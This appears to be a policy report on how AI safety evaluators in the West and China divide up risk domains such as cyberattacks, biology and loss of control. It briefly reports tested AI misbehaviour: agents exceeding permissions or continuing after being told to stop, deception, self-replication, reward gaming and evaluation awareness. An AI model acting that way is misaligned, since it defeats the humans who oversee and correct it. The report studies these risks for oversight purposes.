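Agent B did best throughout, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the system. On Singapore's scenarios, the two institutes got similar results for Agent B's safety but not for its competence. It was fully safe in 100% of runs on one system and 98% on the other, but it completed the tasks fully correctly in 58% of runs on Singapore's system and only 35% on South Korea's.

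Agents could do a task well and still leak information. In a scenario about reporting security flaws, the agents met at least 97% of the criteria for correct work but were fully safe in only 10% of runs.

This is the Network members' best example of replication, although a flaw in the shared scenarios, criteria or judge would have affected both sets of results.

No report of a fourth Network-wide exercise seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The members turned to written guidance instead.

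### A common method for automated tests

In February 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Its first full guide, *Best Practice*, followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automated grading. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, so the United States has had a strong influence on the Network's methods even though it did not take part in the second and third exercises.

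Evaluators should first write down exactly what they want to measure, then check that the benchmark measures it. They should read some of the questions and consider whether the model might have seen them in training. They should also compare the automated grades with human grades on a representative sample, which would have exposed many of the lenient verdicts in the earlier exercises.

The guide also addresses the problem the pilot had with the reading test. Evaluators who compare models should always grade them the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models if they want to know the best each can do. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability should therefore put effort into the prompt, as the US center did.

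Common methods can also give evaluators the same blind spots. If the three institutes in the pilot had agreed in advance to use the UK's basic instructions, they might all have reported a score of about 73 and missed the nine points that a better prompt added. This would increase c, the shared blind spot in the earlier formula. The guide reduces this danger by letting prompts vary, but evaluators who choose from the same public benchmarks will still share some blind spots.

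The guide covers mainly multiple-choice and open-ended tests of what models can do. It leaves out uplift studies and tests of safeguards, agents and behavioral tendencies, all of which evaluators rely on to assess severe risks. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to test what is easy to score automatically. This could affect which risks they test as well as how well they test them. Software can grade a multiple-choice virology test in minutes, but it cannot easily detect whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot over six months.

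### What members share out, and what they leave out

The table shows which risk domains the three Network exercises and the Singapore–South Korea test covered. Three of the four covered privacy, and six of the ten domains were not covered by any of them.

| Risk domain | Joint tests |
|---|---|
| Leaks of private information | February 2025, July 2025, June 2026 |
| Fraud and other nonviolent crime | February 2025, July 2025 |
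| Violent crime | February 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | July 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| Loss of control | None |
| Automated AI research | None |
| Manipulation and influence campaigns | None |
| Emotional dependence | None |

A few agents in the third exercise wrote that they seemed to be in a simulation. This behavior is relevant to loss of control, but the participants noticed it by chance and did not test for it.

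Members divided languages and parts of the work among themselves, but the exercises did not otherwise follow the 2024 proposals for specialization. Some specialization may be developing, since Singapore has led or co-led three tests that involved privacy and the UK led the one on hacking. But neither institute has used these exercises to take responsibility for a domain on behalf of the other members. If the UK stopped testing models for cyberattacks, the exercises would not oblige another member to take over.

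The reason members give most often for concentrating on methods is that small differences in method can change the results. This is a good reason to settle methods before dividing the domains among institutes. An institute that gave up its own biology tests would have to rely on another's, and in the pilot three institutes could not at first agree on a score for school math. But it is a better reason for choosing an easy subject for the first exercise than for leaving severe risks out of later ones, because a method that works for privacy may not work for loss of control, where an agent might deliberately hide what it is doing.

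Secrecy is another reason. According to UK AISI's summary of a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold details of successful jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A joint biology test might require up to ten governments to share questions whose answers could help an attacker.

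Yet the UK and US institutes have already tested models together for biological risks and hacking abilities. Secrecy is also a weak explanation for why the Network has not tested manipulation, since the UK institute has published large persuasion experiments. A basic test of loss of control doesn't need classified information either. Members could run a simple shutdown test in several languages and compare the results.

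Practical limits probably matter too. The exercises mostly used public benchmarks and models that anyone can download. Many tests of severe risks need early access to a new model or a version without safeguards, which smaller institutes may struggle to get. In another paper for the Seoul meeting, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test would inform and to start small.

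The members also lack an agreed way to rank the risks. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists several questions that were still open in February 2026, including what evaluators should prioritize and whether tests should start from a risk model, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Without such accounts, ten governments would find it hard to agree that the next exercise should cover loss of control rather than privacy for a fourth time.

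The work on languages could still improve tests of severe risks. Jailbreak protection was generally weakest outside English, so a model that refuses to help with a pathogen in English might give that help in Swahili or Korean. None of the joint exercises tested this. A few translators with security clearance could check it without sending the questions to every member. Whether a model refused or complied in each language would be much less sensitive than its answers.

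## Arrangements that could assign risk domains to evaluators

The International Network's members have divided languages among themselves, and the European Union pays named organizations to work on named risks. Several other arrangements bring evaluators and developers together, and some could assign risk domains. For each, it helps to know what the participants exchange, whether anyone assigns domains, and what happens to a domain that nobody takes on.

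### Warnings and tests between rival developers

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, attempts to misuse or steal models, and flaws that attackers could exploit, such as a new jailbreak.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can spare five companies from having to discover it themselves. It may also reveal a kind of hazard that none of their own tests would have found. In the earlier formula, that would lower c, the chance that a hazard is of a kind everyone's tests would miss.

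But companies can share only what somebody has already found, and the agreement leaves each company to choose its own tests. If none of them tests whether a model makes lonely users dependent, none has a warning to send, and the lack of warnings looks the same as if they had tested and found no problem. Competition law may also make rivals wary of dividing the testing among themselves.

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could run its tests.

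Anthropic and OpenAI published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, which kept errors down but made the models less useful.

A rival gains from finding faults in a competitor's product, a motive that a paid contractor lacks. It also brings methods that the developer has not used. But when two companies tested each other's models, each ran the tests it already had, and neither measured how good the other's models were at hacking or biology. All the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

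The exercise also depended on goodwill. Around the time the companies were preparing their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Wired reported that Anthropic would still allow access for safety tests, but Anthropic was free to refuse it.

### Common software and common conditions

In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a solver that gives the model each task and any tools it needs, and a scorer that grades the result. An evaluator can change one part and keep the rest, for example by running the same hacking tasks but letting the model use more processing. A public library offers more than 100 ready-made tests. METR, which had built its own testing platform, later began moving to Inspect.

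Shared software makes replication easier. A common tool would have prevented some of the scoring differences in the International Network's pilot, although a bug in that tool could have given all three institutes the same wrong score.

Nobody uses the Inspect library to decide which evaluators test which risks. It may even lead more evaluators to test the same risks, because it makes popular benchmarks easier to run. If nobody has written a test for a risk domain, the library doesn't show users that one is missing.

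Third-party evaluators formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, in late 2025, with METR, Transluce and SecureBio among its members. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside tests. If enough evaluators insist on the same conditions, a developer will have more trouble finding one that accepts worse terms.

The standard concerns how members work with developers, and each member still chooses its own subjects. The association would be a natural place to divide the domains because its members already specialize. But it would need money to get a neglected domain tested, and a developer could still refuse access.

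### Registers of tests and licenses by specialty

In a June executive order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer (CGTN, 2026). Participants look for software flaws and ways to fix them. That could protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it would not show which models still need a biology test.

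A clearinghouse for AI tests could be a register. Before starting a test, an evaluator would enter the model, the risk domain and the type of access, and it would mark the test as finished afterwards. The questions and results could stay secret. Two institutes that were about to run similar virology tests would find out in time for one to change its method, and an empty row would show before the model's release that no one had registered a test in that domain.

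In 1990 OECD members agreed to jointly investigate widely produced chemicals, and "sponsor countries" took responsibility for assessing particular ones. Government institutes could sponsor AI risk domains in the same way. However, an institute responsible for loss-of-control risks would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

A licensing system could instead match auditors to the domains they understand, as accreditation already does for ordinary testing laboratories. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, an accrediting body lists the specific tests that a laboratory is competent to perform, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water cannot use that status to certify crash helmets. An AI evaluator could hold a license for virology but not for cyberattacks. Congress could write this into the draft bill that would let the US center license private auditors.

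If auditors were licensed by risk domain, developers would know whom to hire, and domains without a licensed auditor would be easy to identify. But licensing alone would not require anyone to buy a test. It might even widen the gaps in testing, because an accrediting body needs agreed methods before it can judge an auditor's competence, and neglected domains are the least likely to have such methods.

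### The dispute over who tests first

An informal division of testing can be fragile, as Britain's early access to American models shows. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organizations, without giving it to the UK institute. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

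The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that month that it had not received the model. He said the institute still had strong relationships with all the leading developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes both accounts. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also argued that the developers were American companies.

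Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The White House's request is a more likely explanation for the missing test than a wish to avoid a critical examiner, but these reports do not establish when the White House made the request or whether it was Anthropic's only reason.

The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, but that seems inconsistent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had tested Astra before its release. US agencies may have tested Astra first without disclosing it, or the administration may have made an exception.

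The American argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, so a government has reason to secure its own networks early. But the UK institute also finds flaws that American developers then fix, and a delay postpones those fixes. The two governments could have tested the model at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

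Testing in sequence can also take up much of a model's useful life. If US agencies used their full 30 days under the executive order and the UK institute then took 20 business days, testing would take about 58 of the 69 days between the card for Mythos 5.1 and the announcement of Mythos 5.2.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the UK institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the report, which described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 includes the institute's tests, which is consistent with the report.

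No outside evaluator visibly replaced the institute in the meantime. The institute had tested the cyberattack skills of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists no outside tester for those skills. US agencies may have tested them in secret, but customers and allied governments still lost a public, independent check on one of the model's most dangerous abilities.

The administration described its message to the companies as a request, but Anthropic might have hesitated to refuse. Bloomberg reported that the US government had earlier that year blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

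So the UK institute needs the developer's consent and, in practice, may also need the White House's. This weakens the case for giving each country its own domain. If the International Network's members had relied on Britain for all their cyber tests, the request would have left all of them without a test of Mythos 5.1. A backup would help only if the same decision could not also block it. METR, an American nonprofit, kept its access to Mythos 5.1 throughout, so a private American evaluator could have been a suitable backup for cyber tests.

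### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

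1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Companies should also keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
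4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord lists risks for the internal controls but has no separate list for the auditor. In biology, for instance, one auditor might read the developer's test records and confirm that staff acted on the results. Another might hire virologists to test the model again. Both could claim to have assessed whether the controls work, but only the second audit would add a new test of the risk.

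The accord also does not name nuclear weapons, manipulation or emotional dependence as risks. Its list is not exhaustive, so a company could ask its auditor to examine them, but the accord does not clearly require this. Its references to alignment and unintended hacking partly cover loss of control.

An audit of controls can still find problems that a test of a model would miss. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff raised months before the company's agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor who interviewed those employees might have learned more about the danger than one who ran another hacking benchmark.

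The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published dates agreed with the companies, now listing SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
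| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor hired in December could advise on those standards, but would then be judging its own advice. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

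The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They could use those meetings to give every auditor the same list of risks, or to share the cost of testing a risk that nobody tests now. So far they have announced no plan to do either. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, are not among the six companies.

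### What Illinois asks of auditors

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual outside audits from January 1, 2028, under a law that takes effect in January 2027. On July 6, 2026, it became the third state to regulate these developers, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, a developer hires a qualified, independent third party to check whether it has complied with its own Frontier AI Framework, the safety policy that the law requires it to publish. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

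Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these audits safety audits of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits. "Compliance" is more accurate. If a developer's framework promises a virology test before each release, the auditor can check that the developer ran one, but does not have to test the model or decide whether virology was the right subject.

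According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law does require a developer's framework to address the assessment of catastrophic risks, measures to reduce them, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of using models inside the company. An auditor in Illinois therefore has a clearer basis for judgment than one hired under the accord.

Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois modeled its law in significant part on California's SB 53. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with CBRN weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

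Under such a definition, a framework would have to cover biological weapons and loss of control. Emotional dependence would probably fall outside the definition even if it harmed thousands of people, because the harm would come from many separate conversations. A developer could voluntarily add emotional dependence to its framework, and the auditor could then check whether the developer kept its promise.

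Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification. That is true of compliance, but developers still write the framework that auditors verify. As these accounts describe them, neither the accord nor the Illinois law gives auditors a list of risk domains to test.

### Who checks the auditors

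Both arrangements also assume that qualified auditors exist. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the profession Illinois is relying on does not exist. Illinois has left until 2028 to build it, while the six companies in the accord gave themselves four weeks from the announcement of the deadline. The companies may hire existing evaluators, which could take specialists away from testing models.

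Supporters often compare AI auditors to financial ones. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to investigate and verify safety protocols and legal compliance much as accounting firms do. But AI evaluators have no standards for dangerous-capability tests comparable to accountants' common rules for what belongs in a company's books. Financial auditors also have an inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to examine the work of firms that audit listed companies.

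The accord has no such inspector. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might also accept a narrow scope and issue a favorable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. A report that covered only cyber controls, for example, would provide no reassurance about biological risks.

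Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules, but the objection is still sound. Desai wants auditors to state what they left out, disclose their business ties and submit to independent quality reviews. Published lists of exclusions would be especially useful, because readers could compare them across all six companies and see which risks no auditor had examined.

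Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither skill qualifies someone to judge every part of an AI system, which supports licensing by specialty or having a lead auditor hire specialists.

Illinois has a partial check, because state officials receive the reports and the public can read redacted versions. An attorney general's office could spot an audit that skipped part of a framework, but it would probably need outside experts to judge the quality of a virology test. The ban on financial interests also needs careful interpretation. If it covered every business relationship, it might exclude SecureBio, which licenses its tests to developers, from auditing biology controls. If it covered only shares in the company, an auditor could check controls it had been paid to design.

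The table compares the arrangements. The register and the licenses are proposals that no one had put into practice for AI testing by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What participants exchange | Does anyone assign domains? | What happens to a domain nobody picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Warnings about flaws, threats and capabilities | No | Nobody has a warning to share |
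| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Access to models; test results | No, each company chose its own tests | It stays untested |
| Inspect | Software and ready-made tests | No | Someone has to build a test first |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Common conditions for outside tests | No | No member has to take it |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Software flaws and fixes | No, it deals only with cybersecurity | It is outside the clearinghouse's purpose |
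| Register of tests (proposal) | Plans for tests and notice of completion | Only if members agree to sponsor domains | The gap becomes visible |
| Licenses by specialty (proposal) | Proof of an auditor's competence | No, but each license names a domain | The lack of auditors becomes visible |
| UK institute's early access | Access to models; test results | No, and developers or the White House can block a test | No named outsider replaced the institute's cyber tests of Mythos 5.1 |
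| White House accord | An auditor's assessment of internal controls | No, though it names some risks for the controls | The auditor can leave it out |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | A report on compliance with the developer's framework | No, the developer writes the framework within legal limits | The auditor has no promise to check |

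## How Chinese coverage of risk domains compares with Western coverage

China has a list of risks that companies must test for, which the new American arrangements for auditors lack, but the list applies to AI services for the public and mostly concerns what a chatbot says. Chinese evaluators also test models for cyberattacks, deception and other severe risks. Those tests are largely voluntary, and readers often learn little about which model did badly.

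### Who tests models in China

China has no single body equivalent to the UK institute. The closest is probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark in 2024 and invites companies to submit their models. In March 2026 it opened registration for tests to be held in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize results, according to Ding (2026), *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

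Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that also develops models. It has no regulatory power but influences standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired a new working group on AI safety since March 2026. The group belongs to TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state center for evaluating security.

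Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that tests models, advises on safety policy and writes a newsletter about AI safety in China. It has no official authority. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers that reached version 2.0 in July 2026.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment are closely linked. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belongs to both, as do most of the other researchers behind the institute's main benchmark. Neither body is known to have the power to demand access to a model.

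The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings together leading experts. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. It doesn't seem to have published model tests of its own, so it is better described as a forum than an evaluator.

The organization with real power over companies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also guides TC260's work on AI safety.

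### How rules on content direct testing

The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies have issued binding rules on generative AI services (2023), the labeling of AI-made content (2025) and AI services that interact like people (2026). The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, lists these rules along with a 2026 policy on AI agents in its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

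Under the 2023 rules, a company must carry out a security assessment and register if its public service could shape opinion or mobilize people. TC260's 2024 standard for these services specifies how to test them. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The list begins with political content, such as incitement to overthrow the state, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

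TC260's final national standards on AI security, published in 2025, still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

A Chinese company cannot legally offer a chatbot to the public without registering, so it has a strong reason to pay for content tests before any others. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in May 2026, found that people in the industry were still focused mainly on issues such as American chip restrictions, registration, content compliance and copyright. Anthropic's new hacking model had alarmed governments that spring, but it did not change the requirements for launching a chatbot in China.

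The rules also influence what testers treat as a hazard. CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, found that 6% of it involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. Western evaluators read the same kind of text mainly for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something. Two evaluators could therefore both report testing a model's reasoning but have looked for different things.

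The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese "AI safety" test may deal with data protection or insecure code. CAICT's 2026 program, for example, included tests of phones, development platforms and automated security tools.

### What official documents say about severe risks

The main official document is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the guide by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. TC260 published the first edition in 2024 and has updated it every September since.

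The 2025 edition warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the second warning a significant development but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, because it amounted to stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from such models. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the edition a "major leap" because its core aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

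TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026. In the preface, the committee describes a jump in the automation and scale of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also says that AI systems are showing signs of improving themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of development could exceed human control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and a new appendix covers AI agents. The committee also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

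The Framework is not binding, so a company that skips a test of loss of control does not break the law. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That gives companies a reason to read it.

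Other official documents cover AI risks less evenly. A government white paper on arms control from late 2025 discusses the risk that AI could help people misuse chemicals. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI, although Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers and does not directly address AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

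President Xi Jinping referred to AI "loss of control" in a speech in July 2026, the first time he is known to have linked that risk specifically to AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says it is unclear whether China's leaders mean what AI safety researchers mean by the term. A leader may worry that a system will disrupt society or escape political control without worrying that it will deceive its developers.

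TC260's list of priorities is a better guide to what companies will soon have to test. In April 2026 the committee listed six subjects, including agents, human-like services, data protection and AI guardrails. The list doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though work on agents could cover part of the last two.

### The main Chinese tests of severe risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, the laboratory considered where a model operates, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make it possible. It then placed models in a green, yellow or red zone, using a yellow line as an early warning and a red line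 to mark an unacceptable outcome.

No model crossed a red line. Only some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and no model crossed it for cyberattacks or AI research. The cyberattack result is now badly out of date, because models have since broken into carefully secured networks in the UK institute's tests.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas, which do not include biological and chemical risks or collusion. The update uses more complex hacking scenarios and tests whether one model can persuade another. For AI research, it examines whether agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, which the laboratory calls "mis-evolution". It also tests ways to reduce the risks.

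Some of these tests have the same label as Western ones but measure different things. METR estimates how much AI speeds up research inside a company. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether an agent becomes less safe as it changes itself, so its result would not show whether a developer is close to automating its own engineers. To test persuasion, the UK institute's researchers used people as the audience, while the laboratory used models. Using models is cheaper and easier to repeat for every new model, but people may not react as models do.

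Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform can show whether a risk is growing, which a one-time test cannot do.

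Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved but that safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. In August, after releasing version 2.0 of its platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could come from the new version's methods, so the August figures are weaker evidence of a trend than repeated tests with the same method would be.

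Shanghai AI Laboratory's update doesn't cover biology, so Concordia AI is probably the main public source of regular Chinese tests in that domain. China's coverage of biology therefore has the same weakness as America's, which is that it relies mainly on one organisation, in America's case SecureBio. Concordia AI also wrote a safety framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, a developer, so it is rating a partner if its platform includes Z.ai's models.

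CAICT has tested the most clearly identified group of Chinese models. In July 2025 it released results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Ding found that CAICT anonymized most of its reported results, so a business could not tell which two models were high-risk.

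CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. In the first results of the year, agents that run on users' devices rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and that the rest had no known date.

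*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tests that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains. Some place models inside simulated operating systems and databases, and others give them long tasks. The World Internet Conference, in a report Zeng co-led, says some models exceeded their permissions in these tests or kept going after a human told them to stop.

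### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers publish less about severe risks than the leading American developers do, but this began to change in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's Z.ai and the American company xAI had shared more about how they assess risk, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. It also criticized developers across the field for testing a narrow range of risks and for outside reviews that were far from independent.

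Z.ai has gone further in public than other Chinese developers. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also opened a website to disclose software flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. These numbers show that the models are useful to defenders and, by implication, to attackers. But they don't measure the models against a danger threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from them how close GLM-5.3 came to being too dangerous to release.

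In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers of open models should trigger safety measures at lower levels of capability than developers of closed ones. After release, the developer of an open model cannot tighten its filters for everyone or stop people from retraining it to remove the safeguards.

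The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse than closed release does. They still adopt the earlier guide's red lines for loss of control. Their reasoning is sound for deciding whether to publish weights, but a developer that used the framework as its whole test plan might neglect loss of control, which is a risk whether or not the weights are published.

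Other developers have taken smaller steps. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards, and Kimi's measures to curb cyber offense. The US center and the UK institute had published a critical assessment of Kimi K3 three months earlier, which may have influenced the company, although the timing does not prove it.

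### The comparison by domain

The table lists tests by outside evaluators, with publication dates. It leaves out developers' tests of their own models unless the law requires those tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as an outside evaluator even though it develops models. A dash means the table has no example.

| Pattern | Risk domain | Chinese evaluators | Western evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
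| Both | Cyberattack skills | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026; Concordia AI, 2025 | UK institute, December 2026; Irregular, 2026 |
| Both | Biological and chemical weapons | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025; Concordia AI, 2025 | SecureBio, 2026 |
| Both | Loss of control and deception | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026; Beijing institute, February 2026 | UK institute, November 2026; Apollo Research, 2026 |
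| Both | Automated AI research | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
| Both | Persuasion | Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | UK institute, December 2025 |
| Mainly China | Politically sensitive content | CAICT and Ant Group, 2025; companies' tests for registration | US center, on Chinese models, 2025 |
| Mainly China | Agents on phones and other devices | CAICT, early 2026 | – |
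| Mainly China | Collusion between AI systems | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | – |
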